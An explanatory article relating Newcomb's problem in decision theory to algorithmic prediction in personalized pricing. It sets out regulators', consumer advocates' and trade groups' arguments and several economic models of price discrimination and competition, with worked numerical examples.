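# AI prediction of consumer choices: Newcomb-like offers, personalized pricing and consumer protection

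## Newcomb's problem and the ways a seller can use a prediction

Newcomb's problem is a puzzle in decision theory, the study of rational choice. Someone predicts what you will choose, sets the payoffs according to that prediction, and then lets you choose. Some sellers can now do something that looks similar, because software firms offer retailers tools that estimate how a particular customer will behave and adjust a price, coupon or web page accordingly. These are Newcomb-like offers, meaning commercial offers whose terms depend on a prediction of how the buyer will respond to them. Philosophers, economists and regulators disagree about how close the similarity is and whether such offers leave buyers worse off.

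### The two boxes

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* sets out the usual version. You face a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1 million or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor with a good record has already guessed your choice. She put the million in the opaque box if she expected you to take only that box, and left it empty if she expected you to take both. You know all of this except the prediction.

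| | She expected one box | She expected both |
|---|---|---|
| You take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The argument for taking both boxes starts from the fact that the predictor has already made her prediction. In either column of the table, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more. Let q be your probability that the million is there. The opaque box alone is worth q × $1,000,000, and both boxes together are worth q × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Your choice cannot change q, so taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever q is. This is the reasoning of causal decision theory, the rule of choosing the act with the best expected effects while treating an earlier prediction as fixed.

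Evidential decision theory is the rule of choosing the act with the highest expected payoff given that one chooses it, so the choice counts as evidence of what the predictor foresaw. Most people who take one box find it full, and most who take both find that box empty. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, calculates that with a predictor who is right 90% of the time, the expected payoff is $900,000 for one box and $101,000 for both. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, expresses the difference between the theories in notation. An evidential reasoner picks the act a that maximizes E(U | A = a), the expected payoff given that one does a. A causal reasoner maximizes E(U(a)), the expected payoff if an outside intervention set one's act to a. The two quantities differ when an act is a sign of something good that it does not cause.

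Nozick favored taking two boxes, and in Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, a 1974 magazine column, he defended the choice with a parallel case. A man knows that his father is one of two men, one of whom carried a gene that kills its carriers in their thirties and also inclines them to scholarship. The son would somewhat rather be an academic than a baseball player. If he chooses baseball because that would be evidence that the other man is his father, he gives up the life he prefers without changing who his father is. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild" and asked people who take one box to explain why their reasoning is any better.

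Yudkowsky and Soares answer in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) that a gene does not model anyone's reasoning, whereas a good predictor does. They compare the predictor's model and the chooser's own deliberation to two calculators doing the same sum. If the chooser's answer were different, the predictor's would be too. Under their theory, the chooser asks which output of their decision procedure would have the best result, and so takes one box but still ignores the gene. The argument requires a predictor that models how the chooser decides. A retailer that sorts customers by postcode and past purchases may not do this, in which case its prediction is more like the gene.

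Another argument for taking one box is that people who do so end up richer. Causal decision theorists reply that the problem rewards irrationality. But they can accept, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, that someone who expects to meet the predictor should develop a disposition to take one box, because that disposition will cause a favorable prediction. Similarly, a shopper may be able to change an offer by acting before the seller makes a prediction, even if it is too late to change it afterwards.

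People still disagree about whether to take one box or both. Of the first 148 readers whose letters Nozick went through for Gardner, 89 would take one box and 37 would take both. Professional philosophers lean towards taking both, by 39% to 31% in PhilPapers' *Survey Results* from 2020. Among the 48 decision theorists in the same poll, 73% favored two boxes and 21% favored one, according to a breakdown titled *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*.

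### How accurate the predictor must be

The two theories conflict only if the predictor is accurate enough, and the required accuracy depends on the stakes. Call the sure sum S and the possible sum L, and let p be the probability that the prediction is right, the same for people who take one box and people who take both. Someone who takes one box can expect pL. Someone who takes both can expect S + (1 − p)L. Evidential reasoning favors one box when

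pL > S + (1 − p)L,

which rearranges to

p > 1/2 + S/(2L).

For $1,000 and $1 million, the threshold is 0.5005, barely better than a coin toss. If L is only ten times S, it rises to 0.55. For $1 and $3, which are closer to the stakes in a shop, it is 2/3. When S equals L, the threshold is 1, so even a perfect predictor could not make one box the better bet.

Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, derived the same threshold and remarked that it is "not a very high standard of reliability". Nozick had doubted that so weak a predictor would divide anyone. If she were right only 60% of the time, he presumed, everybody would take both boxes. Neal thinks he was mistaken and that many people would still take one. By the evidential sums they would have good reason to, since at p = 0.6 one box is worth $600,000 and both are worth $401,000. (All of these figures assume that a person's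 satisfaction rises in step with the money.)

For Lewis, the threshold applies to the average of the predictor's accuracy for people who take the sure sum and its accuracy for people who decline it, so the predictor need not be equally good with both groups. A predictor's overall hit rate can therefore mislead. Suppose that 95 of every 100 subscribers renew and a company predicts that everyone will. It is right 95% of the time, but its accuracy is 100% for renewers and 0% for leavers. The average is 50%, which is too low to meet the threshold at any stakes.

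The prediction also has to be accurate for the person choosing, given everything that person knows. Neal examines a story by other philosophers in which the predictor asks the chooser only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. She is, and she knows that her classmates overwhelmingly favor taking both boxes. She can therefore work out that the opaque box is empty before she decides, so her choice tells her nothing more about what is in it. Neal observes that advocates of both theories widely agree on taking both boxes once the chooser can tell what is in the opaque one.

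The predictor in Newcomb's problem does not have to be a person. Lewis pointed out that a computer could make the forecast and trigger the payment by itself, without anyone forming a belief about the chooser. A pricing system that no employee watches could be the predictor.

### Prices, and what buyers keep

A seller uses prices instead of the boxes in Newcomb's problem. A buyer's willingness to pay is the highest price at which they would still buy, and consumer surplus is that amount minus the price they actually pay. For example, a good that costs nothing to make might have one seller and five buyers, who would pay $10, $8, $6, $4 and $3 for one unit each. The seller must charge them all the same price, called a uniform price.

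| Price | Buyers | Profit | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 1 | $10 | $0 |
| $8 | 2 | $16 | $2 |
| $6 | 3 | $18 | $6 |
| $4 | 4 | $16 | $12 |
| $3 | 5 | $15 | $16 |

The seller earns the most, $18, by charging $6. The first buyer keeps $4 of surplus, the second keeps $2, and the third pays exactly what the good is worth to him. The last two don't buy, although they value the good at a combined $7 and serving them would cost nothing, so $7 of possible benefit is lost at this price.

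A uniform price can change over time. Under dynamic pricing, prices change with time, stock or demand but are the same for everyone at a given moment. Ride-hailing fares that rise in a busy neighborhood are dynamic to the extent that they respond to local demand and not to the rider. Personalized pricing, which critics call surveillance pricing, uses data about a person to set that person's price or discount. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, defined the practice more narrowly when it announced a draft policy in August 2026, as using personal data to set prices by what a company believes an individual is willing to spend. The narrower definition helps distinguish personalized pricing from insurance and credit pricing, which has always differed from person to person. The FTC's draft, *Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing*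 (2026), treats those differences as reflecting risk. Charging a bad driver more because he costs the insurer more is different from charging him more because he is willing to pay it.

The limiting case is perfect price discrimination, in which the seller charges each buyer the most they are willing to pay and leaves no consumer surplus. A monopolist with perfect knowledge could do this in theory. The FTC expects real sellers to fall short because they will misjudge people and, in most markets, face competitors.

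### What a seller can fit to the prediction

A seller can adjust other terms besides the price. The FTC's *Surveillance Pricing 6(b) Study* (2025) presents early staff findings based on documents from six firms that supply or advise on pricing tools, including Mastercard and McKinsey. The staff grouped the tools by what they adjust. Their examples were hypothetical, and some of the firms objected to the suggestion that their products set individual prices.

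Price-targeting tools use data on customers and market conditions to produce a price, sometimes within milliseconds. Many of them set prices for broad groups of customers. An office-supplies chain, for example, might set each store's prices according to what a nearby competitor charges, then show website visitors the prices of whichever store seems closest to them. Everyone who appears to be in the same area would see the same prices.

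With a discount or a retention offer (a deal for a customer who seems about to leave), the list price stays the same and the seller decides who pays less. The FTC staff imagined a pharmacy that leaves its regular customers out of a promotion because they will probably buy anyway, and sends the codes to occasional customers who may stop shopping there. The pharmacy needs to predict uplift, the change in a person's chance of buying that an offer causes, rather than the chance itself. If a $10 product costs nothing to make and a $2 coupon would raise a regular's chance of buying from 95% to 96%, the coupon reduces expected revenue from that customer from $9.50 to $7.68. If the same coupon raises an occasional customer's chance from 20% to 35%, expected revenue rises from $2.00 to $2.80. The pharmacy therefore charges the regular customer full price because it predicts that customer's loyalty.

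A seller can also keep its prices the same and use predictions to tailor what it shows each customer and when. In another of the FTC staff's examples, a shop infers that a customer is a new parent and puts expensive baby thermometers on the first page of search results. Each thermometer may cost the same for everybody, but the parent is more likely to buy an expensive one. In an example of timing, a visitor to a betting site lingers on the homepage and moves the cursor toward the button that closes the tab, and a pop-up of popular sporting events appears. Newcomb's predictor finishes before the chooser starts to deliberate, whereas the betting site reacts to the deliberation, so hesitating affects the offer.

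### Three views

Observers take three views of where this leads. The first is that sellers will use prediction to extract value, such as the $6 that the first two of the five buyers keep. The Center for American Progress warns in *5 Ways the FTC Can Protect Americans From AI-Fueled Surveillance Pricing* that AI is making the practice "more intrusive, unfair, and opaque", and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) has joined consumer groups in urging the FTC to treat it as an unfair practice. The second view is that prediction will mostly bring discounts to people like the last two buyers, while rival sellers limit what anyone can charge. Truth on the Market's *Fine Print for Every Price* (2026) supports part of this view, arguing that personalized prices will not precisely identify what a consumer would pay and that competition will constrain them. The third view is that ordinary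 sales lack Newcomb's structure, because a buyer who can see the price learns nothing about it from his own choice. The philosopher Arif Ahmed, whom Neal quotes in order to disagree, wrote that no real person has ever faced or will ever face Newcomb's problem, though decision theorists have designed an artificial sale, the adversarial offer, to trap buyers who reason causally. The third view is compatible with either of the others, because a seller can overcharge someone who sees every term. Much of the disagreement is about facts: how accurately machines predict individual choices, who gains and who loses when prices follow the predictions, how many sellers work this way, and how buyers behave once they know of it. Researchers have begun to test buyers' behavior in experiments with human choosers. The rest of the disagreement is about whether the law should require sellers to disclose personalized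 prices or stop using personal data to set them.

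## The case that prediction will let sellers take more from buyers

Consumer and privacy groups, including Consumer Reports, EPIC and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), make most of the case that prediction will cost buyers money. They expect sellers to learn enough about each buyer to keep most of what buyers now gain from a purchase. They also expect visible prices and cheaper rivals to protect buyers less than they do now. *Surveillance Pricing*, an essay on the law and political economy site LPE Project, describes the sellers' objective as "maximum extraction". EFF would oppose surveillance pricing even if it lowered prices, because it believes nobody should have to trade their right to privacy for a discount. The groups' economic arguments, unlike this one, depend on facts about buyers and markets.

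### Charging each buyer the most they would pay

In its testimony on a grocery-pricing bill, *(Maryland) H.B. 895*, EPIC argues that retailers have long wanted to charge each customer the most that customer would pay, and that personal data and algorithms now let them do so. With the five buyers who would pay $10, $8, $6, $4 and $3, perfect price discrimination would raise profit from $18 at the uniform price of $6 to $31, and cut consumer surplus from $6 to zero. Of the extra $13, $6 would come from the first two buyers, who keep it under the uniform price, and $7 from the last two, who don't buy at that price. The last two would get the good but be no better off, because they would pay all that it is worth to them.

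A real seller would approach this result gradually. Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *Personalised Pricing*, explain that sellers sort customers into groups, and that smaller, more uniform groups allow prices closer to what each member would pay. A seller offering an ordinary student discount assumes that all students are short of money, but an online shop could use students' neighborhoods and devices to guess which are richer and charge them more. The table shows the most profitable prices as the seller sorts the five buyers into smaller groups.

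| Groups the seller can tell apart | Prices | Profit | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $6 | $18 | $6 |
| First three; last two | $6; $3 | $24 | $7 |
| First; second and third; last two | $10; $6; $3 | $28 | $3 |
| Every buyer | $10; $8; $6; $4; $3 | $31 | $0 |

With two groups, profit rises, nobody pays more than before, and consumer surplus rises by $1. A company's higher revenue therefore does not prove that its customers are losing, which weakens EPIC's argument that companies cannot mean to save customers money, since they describe these tools as ways to raise revenue. Buyers as a whole lose only when the sorting becomes finer.

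EPIC has a better argument about discounts, which is that a seller can charge people more than it used to while giving all of them a discount. A store could raise the list price of a $5 box of cereal to $9 and then offer every customer a different discount. Someone who gets $2 off would pay $7 and might think it a bargain.

Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius say that for sellers to take more in this way, they must be able to tell customers apart, have enough market power to charge more than their costs, and prevent customers who pay less from reselling to those who pay more. Resale is easy to prevent for plane tickets and hotel rooms. To reach the bottom row of the table, the seller would also need a nearly exact estimate for every buyer, which Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius think unlikely. A seller who asks the first buyer for $11 loses the sale, so a seller with uncertain estimates has reason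 to ask for less and leave the buyer some surplus. EFF complains that personalized prices often rest on false information. Such errors can lead a seller to overcharge someone, but they also make it harder to take everyone's surplus.

### Pricing on need and haste

Necessity and desperation affect willingness to pay, as well as taste, as *Explaining Surveillance Pricing and Other Data-Driven Pricing Practices* (Geoghegan, McBrien and colleagues, 2026), a guide from EPIC and the Consumer Federation of America, points out. Suppose a parent would pay $6 for a thermometer on an ordinary afternoon, but $10 at two in the morning when a child has a fever and the other shops have closed. If the price is $6 for everyone, the parent keeps $4 of surplus that night. A seller who can detect the emergency can charge $10. Groundwork Collaborative's *Your Data, Their Profit*, testimony to a US Senate hearing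 in August 2026, calls surveillance pricing "personalized price gouging".

The advocates' most vivid examples are hypothetical. A second EFF post cites the FTC staff's example of baby thermometers as a government finding that companies may charge parents more "in a time of need", but the staff offered it only as an illustration. Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, warned that an airline might charge more to a traveler who has to attend a funeral. The letter *Assembly Bill 2564* (2026), by Consumer Reports and the California advocacy group TechEquity Action, repeats Khan's warning and labels it hypothetical.

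Sellers can buy data that might reveal this kind of need. At the same Senate hearing, Hedges (2026) described consumer profiles that yield "signals" of a person's urgency, brand loyalty and sensitivity to price. EPIC lists categories that data brokers use, including older people in financial difficulty and people with symptoms of depression. An essay on Notice & Comment, a blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, describes an FTC complaint alleging that the broker Gravy Analytics used location data to sort people by medical condition and religious belief, then sold the results.

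A seller may not need to know why someone will accept a high price. Geoghegan and colleagues describe insurers that estimate how likely a customer is to accept a higher premium without shopping around. The estimate would be equally useful to the insurer whether the customer was busy, trusting or ill. A buyer may also accept a high price because someone else is paying. The American Prospect (2025) suggests that Uber could charge more when a rider books with a company credit card.

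The advocates' most serious worry is that the people with the fewest alternatives will pay the highest prices. The office-supplies chain Staples once charged website visitors less if they were within about 20 miles of a competitor's store. Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius note that, although Staples did not intend it, customers with lower incomes paid more on average because they tended to live farther from its competitors.

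However, poverty also limits what people can pay, so a seller who predicts willingness to pay will often charge poorer customers less. Some of the cases in the Consumer Reports letter fit this pattern: hotel sites quoted higher prices to people searching from the San Francisco Bay Area, and the travel site Orbitz steered Mac users toward more expensive hotels. The poorest buyers will pay the most only if their lack of alternatives raises what they will pay by more than their lack of money reduces it. This is most likely for things that people cannot postpone or do without, such as medicine or a trip to a funeral. Rivals must also fail to offer a better price. Someone flying to a funeral can avoid a higher fare if just one airline on the route charges the ordinary fare.

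### Prices that buyers cannot compare

The traveler still has to find that fare. Consumer Reports and TechEquity Action call comparison shopping "an engine of market competition", because retailers have to compete on price only if customers can easily find the best one. They argue that discounts tied to apps and memberships make the search slower and more frustrating. Suppose that checking a second store means installing its app and creating an account, and that you would pay $3 to avoid the trouble. Your usual store can then charge you up to $3 more than the second store without making it worthwhile for you to check, even if you correctly guess the second store's price.

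Personalized prices also make it harder for buyers to learn from one another. EFF expects that consumer advocates will be less able to publish useful price comparisons, and regulators less able to spot unlawful pricing. Lee Hepner, a lawyer at the American Economic Liberties Project, argues in *Testimony of Lee A. Hepner* (2026) that shoppers may no longer be able to tell the going price. Someone who sees a price of $15 may assume that everybody pays it, when other people are paying anything from $12 to $18. EPIC adds that people who do not know about the practice have no reason to shop elsewhere. Doha Mekki, a former official in the US Justice Department's Antitrust Division, told The American Prospect that she feared companies would charge more "in ways that ordinary people will not be able to combat". The Center for American Progress thinks disclosure alone is too weak and wants consumers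 to control how their information affects prices.

But to choose between two shops, you only need to know what each would charge you, not what your neighbor pays. You can then take the lower price, even if both shops used your data to set their prices. Secrecy about other people's prices therefore prevents competition only if a second price becomes hard to get, or if most buyers had been relying on other people to compare prices.

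Many buyers probably rely on other shoppers to keep prices down, especially for groceries, since few people check the price of every item at several stores. A store that charges everyone the same price has to keep it low if it wants to retain the customers who do compare, and everyone else benefits. If the store can predict who compares prices, it can give the low price to those customers and charge the rest more. The argument is therefore strongest where careful shoppers were keeping prices down for everyone and the store can identify them.

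### Rivals with the same predictions

Comparing prices helps a buyer only if the prices differ. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (Jo, Creel and colleagues, 2025) describes how rival firms could offer the same customer the same price without agreeing to. If the firms train their algorithms on similar data, or buy them from the same supplier, the algorithms will tend to make the same mistakes about the same people. If one firm then refuses a customer a discount, its rivals probably will too.

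In their model, two firms sell an identical good, and each can offer a customer either the full price or a fixed discount. Some customers would pay the full price and the rest would pay only the discounted one. Each firm uses an algorithm to predict which kind each customer is, and offers the discount to those it predicts would not pay full price. If both firms offer the same price, a customer who is willing to pay it picks a firm at random. If the offers differ, most of the customers who would pay full price take the cheaper offer, but a fraction σ, between zero and one half, buy at the higher price, perhaps because they did not look at both. Customers who would pay only the discounted price buy if at least one firm offers it to them. Jo and colleagues treat the two prices as given and assume that both firms know how accurate and how similar the algorithms are.

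Suppose the full price is $3, the discounted price is $1, and the good costs nothing to supply. Three-quarters of customers would pay $3, and σ is 10%. The model then gives these results:

| The firms' algorithms | Customers willing to pay $3 who get a $1 offer | Customers willing to pay only $1 who get no $1 offer | Each firm's profit per customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, 70% accurate | 51% | 9% | $0.89 |
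| Identical, 70% accurate | 30% | 30% | $0.99 |
| Identical, 60% accurate | 40% | 40% | $0.90 |

When the algorithms err independently, a customer who can pay only $1 misses out if both make a mistake, which happens 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time. When the algorithms are identical, they make the same mistakes, so the customer misses out 30% of the time. Customers who would pay $3 also find fewer bargains. Jo and colleagues prove that consumer welfare always falls as the algorithms' errors become more correlated, as long as both firms still find it worthwhile to follow the algorithms' predictions.

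The firms can gain from sharing an algorithm even if it is less accurate. In the table, they earn slightly more with identical algorithms that are right 60% of the time than with independent ones that are right 70% of the time. (Jo and colleagues compare 60% with 72%, but their formulas put the break-even point nearer 71%.) A firm that charges $3 while its rival charges $1 keeps only a tenth of the customers who would pay $3. With identical algorithms, this never happens. The disadvantage is that a firm offering the discount can no longer undercut its rival. For two equally accurate but imperfect algorithms, firms prefer more correlation when

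σ < (Rθ − 1) / (2θ(R − 1)),

where R is the full-price profit divided by the discounted profit, and θ is the share of customers who would pay full price. With the numbers above, the threshold is about 0.42. Firms thus have more reason to match each other when customers do compare prices. If customers stopped comparing, as the advocates also fear, σ would rise towards one half and the firms would gain less from matching, since they would have little undercutting to worry about.

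Jo and colleagues tested the idea on 2018 census data from California, with two simulated firms that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000. Each firm could use a random forest, which was more accurate, or a logistic regression, whose errors were more likely to match those of a rival using the same method. For some prices and values of σ, both firms earned more if both chose the less accurate method. The test used real people's incomes, but purchases were simulated and income stood in for willingness to pay. They present the result as a possibility and suggest that others look for it in real markets.

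Even in the model, firms need not end up with the same algorithm. If the independent algorithms are more accurate, it is also stable for both firms to use them, because a firm that switched alone to the shared one would lose money. A common supplier might lead both firms to use the shared algorithm, and Hepner argues that smaller firms without much data have a financial incentive to hand their pricing to an outside company. Buyers would lose in the way the model predicts only if competing firms used the same supplier or similar data, and their algorithms kept making the same mistakes after each firm added its own customer records. A competitor with an independent algorithm could still undercut them.

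In the best-known legal case about shared pricing software, the US Justice Department accused RealPage, which recommends rents to landlords, of enabling its customers to collude. Geoghegan and colleagues explain that RealPage used competing landlords' private data to recommend rents and discouraged landlords from charging less. RealPage settled without admitting fault. Jo and colleagues model a different mechanism, in which no central company has to coordinate anyone. US law forbids competitors to agree on prices, but a firm is unlikely to break that law if it picks the same algorithm as its rival because that algorithm is the best available. Jo and colleagues propose that courts treat deliberately choosing a correlated algorithm as collusion. They suggest that choosing a less accurate algorithm could count as evidence, because doing so would normally be against the firm's own interest.

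## The case that prediction mostly brings discounts and competition

Retailers have long charged some customers less than others, and defenders of personalized pricing see prediction as a better way to choose who gets a discount. Spivack (2026) writes in *The Price is Right*, a report for the nonprofit Future of Privacy Forum, that personalized prices most commonly take the form of targeted discounts and loyalty programs. A shop might send a coupon to a first-time visitor to its website or a customer who hasn't bought anything for a while. Charging everyone the same price is fairly modern. Spivack repeats the common account that American Quakers pioneered it in the mid-to-late 1800s, when haggling was normal.

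Trade groups add that competition deters sellers from overcharging. *Competition is at the Center of Pricing, Not Personal Data* (2026), from the Retail Industry Leaders Association (RILA), denies that retailers use personal data to raise prices on individual shoppers. The most detailed economic argument is in *Personalized Pricing Is Good, Actually* (2026), by the chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies.

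### Discounts for people who would not otherwise buy

When the seller with five buyers could distinguish only the first three as a group from the last two, profit and consumer surplus both rose. Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius report that economists are generally positive about price discrimination, and cases like this help explain why. It can help a seller recover its fixed costs while serving people with less money.

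CCIA was responding to an article by Gavin Sicard and Hal Singer in The Sling, an economics and competition policy site. Sicard and Singer imagine a grocer who sells eggs for $3.00 but offers them for $2.65 to a shopper who would pay at most $2.65, so the shopper is no better off for buying them. CCIA replies that no store knows exactly how much a shopper would pay, so many stores will price below their best guess to avoid losing the sale. It also cites a field experiment by the economists Jean-Pierre Dubé and Sanjog Misra, in which over 60% of customers would have paid less under personalized prices than under the most profitable uniform price.

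How much a cautious seller leaves the buyer depends on the accuracy of its predictions and on its costs. Suppose a seller knows only that a buyer would pay between $8 and $12, with every amount equally likely, and the good costs nothing to supply. The most profitable price is $8, and the buyer keeps $2 on average. If better data narrow the range to between $9.50 and $10.50, the most profitable price is $9.50 and the buyer keeps 50 cents on average. Higher costs make the seller less cautious because it loses less profit when a buyer refuses. With the wider range and a cost of $7, the most profitable price is $9.50, which more than a third of such buyers would refuse.

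This is a problem for CCIA, which also points out that food retailers' net profits average only about 2%. That is good evidence that grocers are not taking everything shoppers would pay. But a store that makes little on each sale also loses little when it sets a price too high and the shopper doesn't buy. Competitors would therefore be the main limit on its prices, rather than its uncertainty about what shoppers would pay.

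### Which buyers the seller groups together

Finer sorting eliminated the five buyers' gain from coarse sorting, but a seller's information can also group high-value buyers with low-value ones. Suppose the seller can tell only that the $10 and $6 buyers belong to one group and the $8, $4 and $3 buyers to another. It earns the most from the first group by charging $6. It earns $9 from the second by selling to all three at $3, compared with $8 at a price of either $4 or $8. Everyone buys, nobody pays more than the old uniform price, profit is $21 and consumer surplus is $10.

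Bergemann, Brooks and Morris (2015), in *The Limits of Price Discrimination*, worked out everything that a monopolist's information could do to profit and consumer surplus. Let u be consumer surplus, π the seller's profit, π* its profit under the best uniform price, and w* what the good is worth to all the buyers together, minus the cost of making it. Three limits always hold:

u ≥ 0, π ≥ π*, and u + π ≤ w*.

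Buyers will not pay more than the good is worth to them, so they cannot end up worse off by buying. The seller can always ignore its information and charge the uniform price, so its profit cannot fall below the uniform-price profit, π*. Together, the two sides cannot gain more than the total benefit, w*. Bergemann and colleagues proved that every combination of buyer gain and seller profit within these limits can result from some way of grouping the buyers. In the five-buyer example, π* is $18 and w* is $31, so the buyers' combined gain could be anywhere from $0 to $13.

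The proof requires a large population that can be divided in any proportion, but 30 buyers, six of each of the five kinds, are enough to show how buyers can get the maximum. Bergemann and colleagues start with a group that contains everyone with the lowest value. They add just enough of the other buyers that the seller would earn the same from the group at the lowest price as at the uniform price. They then repeat this with the remaining buyers.

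| Who is in the group | Price | Profit | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six $3 buyers; three each of the $4, $6, $8 and $10 buyers | $3 | $54 | $48 |
| Three $4 buyers; two each of the $6, $8 and $10 buyers | $4 | $36 | $24 |
| One each of the $6, $8 and $10 buyers | $6 | $18 | $6 |

Total profit is $108, the same as the seller would earn by charging all 30 buyers $6. Consumer surplus is $78, compared with $36 at the uniform price. In the first two groups the seller would earn just as much by charging $6, so the example assumes that it picks the lower price. With a few more low-value buyers in a group, the lower price would earn more. Kuwahara (2026), in *A Note on 'The Limits of Price Discrimination'*, found an error in the original paper's secondary claim that a grouping with one definite price per group can always reproduce the same outcome, but the main theorem still holds.

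The theorem shows that personal data need not cost buyers money, even when they face a monopolist. It does not show that sellers will use data in ways that help buyers, and there is good reason to think they won't. A seller that could recognize the $10 buyers would not leave three of them in the $3 group. Bergemann and colleagues observe that an internet company selling data to sellers would want to sell as much information as possible. They suggest that a company might choose the groups that are best for buyers if it gave the information away, perhaps under pressure from regulators. Even then, three of the $10 buyers would pay $3, two would pay $4 and one would pay $6, so buyers would still have a reason to disguise how much they are willing to pay.

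The best case for buyers is also harder to reach when the seller offers several products. Haghpanah and Siegel (2021), in *The Limits of Multi-Product Price Discrimination*, show that buyers are sure to capture the whole gain only if the seller would always make the most profit by offering just its best product. Many sellers instead offer inferior versions to separate customers who will pay more from those who won't. *Consumer-Optimal Segmentation* (2024) explains that buyers' surplus and the total benefit then can't both be maximized.

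### Rivals that target the same customers

Competition could make sellers offer low prices that a monopolist would not choose. The classic model is from Thisse and Vives (1988), in *On the Strategic Choice of Spatial Price Policy*. Imagine two shops at opposite ends of a street one mile long, with customers spread evenly along it. Traveling a mile costs a customer $1 in effort, the goods cost nothing to supply, and everyone buys from one shop or the other. (Distance can also stand for taste, so that someone near a shop is someone who strongly prefers its product.)

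If each shop must charge a uniform price, both charge $1. If they can instead see where each customer lives, they can set a price for each one. A customer 0.2 miles from the first shop is 0.8 miles from the second, which will cut its price to zero to win her. The first shop can then charge her at most 60 cents, the value to her of the shorter trip. Only customers right next to a shop pay $1, and the average price falls to 50 cents.

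Both shops would earn more if neither targeted. Per 100 customers, each earns $50 when both charge uniform prices and $25 when both target. But if one shop posts a uniform price and the other then targets, the targeting shop earns $56.25 and its rival $12.50. Each shop therefore earns more by targeting, whatever the other does. Thisse and Vives found that price discrimination is the only equilibrium, meaning the only outcome in which neither firm could gain by changing its pricing alone, even though profits may be higher with uniform prices.

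Some customers lose if tastes are less evenly spread. Suppose the number of residents rises steadily from zero at each end of the street to a peak in the middle. The shops then compete harder for the many people in the middle, and the uniform price is only 50 cents. The targeted price at each address is the same as before, so the 25% of customers who live within a quarter of a mile of a shop pay more than 50 cents. The average price still falls, from 50 cents to 33. Rhodes and Zhou (2024), in *Personalized Pricing and Competition*, prove that, under fairly general conditions, buyers as a whole gain from competitive personalized pricing if everyone would have bought at the uniform price.

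But they find that the result can reverse when uniform prices leave many people out of the market. In one of their two-firm examples, buyers as a whole lose once about 18% of potential customers would not buy at the uniform price. In two others, the thresholds are 24% and 29%. One reason is that some customers value only one firm's product at more than it costs to make. No rival will compete for them, so a firm that knows how much they are willing to pay can charge them that full amount.

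CCIA cites Rhodes and Zhou in support of personalized grocery prices, because nearly everyone buys groceries. This is reasonable for eggs, but it is hard to reconcile with CCIA's other argument, that discounts help people whom the uniform price excludes. If the uniform price excludes few people, discounts bring few new buyers into the market, and if it excludes many, buyers as a whole are more likely to lose. Firms and buyers can both gain in between, but in the first of those examples this happens only when the uniform price excludes between about 11% and 18% of customers. These results also assume that every firm knows exactly what each customer would pay for every product.

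The number of sellers in a country is a poor guide to whether rivals will bid for a particular customer. The National Retail Federation's *How retail pricing, loyalty programs and electronic shelf labels really work* (2026) counts over 600,000 US retailers, but a shopper chooses among the few within reach. The federation also notes that most people could name all the ride-hailing apps, airlines and major hotel booking platforms, and concedes that competition works differently in industries with fewer competitors. It therefore doesn't answer Khan's worry about the traveler flying to a funeral. Rivals also need data on customers. Rhodes and Zhou find that when only some firms can personalize prices, buyers can be worse off than if all firms or none could.

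Jo and colleagues' model, in which buyers lose when rivals' predictions become more alike, seems to contradict Thisse and Vives. The main difference is that Thisse and Vives' firms can keep undercutting each other until one reaches its cost, while Jo and colleagues' firms choose between two fixed prices. If two of those firms predict that a customer will pay $3, both charge $3. Thisse and Vives' more optimistic model fits better where sellers can see and answer each other's offers to the same person, as when a customer shows one insurer a quote from another, than where each offer is hidden in a separate app.

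CCIA and consumer advocates agree that a store can charge extra up to the cost of switching to a rival. CCIA argues that this cost is small for things people buy every week, but the advocates expect app-only discounts to raise it. Giving buyers control of their data might help. *Voluntary Disclosure and Personalized Pricing* (Ali, Lewis and Vasserman, 2019) shows that every type of buyer can gain if buyers decide what each competing firm learns. Rhodes and Zhou explain that buyers who strongly prefer one firm reveal this to its rivals but not to the firm itself, so the rivals make them good offers and the preferred firm has to respond.

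### Why a seller might not want a perfect algorithm

Even a monopolist may lose money if its predictions are too good, because customers may stop coming. In *When Does It Pay to Invest in Pricing Algorithms?*, Wang, Li and Kopalle consider customers who must make an effort to visit a store before they learn its price and how much they like the product. In their numerical example, half the customers will turn out to value the product at $3 and half at $1, and the effort of visiting is equivalent to losing 10 cents. When customers arrive, the store's algorithm predicts whether each one values the product at $3 or $1.

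With a poor algorithm, the store ignores the predictions and charges everyone $3. Customers can't gain from a visit, so nobody comes. Once the algorithm is right at least two-thirds of the time, the store does best by charging $3 to customers it predicts will pay $3 and $1 to the rest. Customers can then gain only if they value the product at $3 and the algorithm mistakes them for someone who would pay only $1. With an error rate of e, this happens with probability e/2 and saves them $2, so a visit is worth e dollars on average. At an error rate of 20%, a visit is worth 20 cents and costs 10 cents. At 5%, it is worth only 5 cents, so customers stay away.

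The store therefore earns most, $1.85 per customer, when its algorithm is right 90% of the time. If the algorithm gets any better, the store earns nothing. Promising to ignore the predictions doesn't help, because the store will want to use them once customers have made the trip. Wang and colleagues conclude that a ban on profiling could help both sides by making the promise credible. For example, if the less eager customers valued the product at $2 instead of $1, a store without an algorithm would charge everyone $2. Customers would visit and come out 40 cents ahead on average after the cost of the trip, while a store known to have a nearly perfect algorithm would have no customers. The argument that too much accuracy hurts the store therefore also supports regulation, which the trade groups oppose.

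The restraint also depends on customers knowing roughly how accurate the algorithm is. People who don't know that a store predicts what they will pay will visit anyway, at least until they notice that they never get a bargain. Regular grocery shoppers might learn this from experience, but someone who books one hotel room a year probably would not. Even a very accurate algorithm would not deter customers who can check a price at home in a few seconds.

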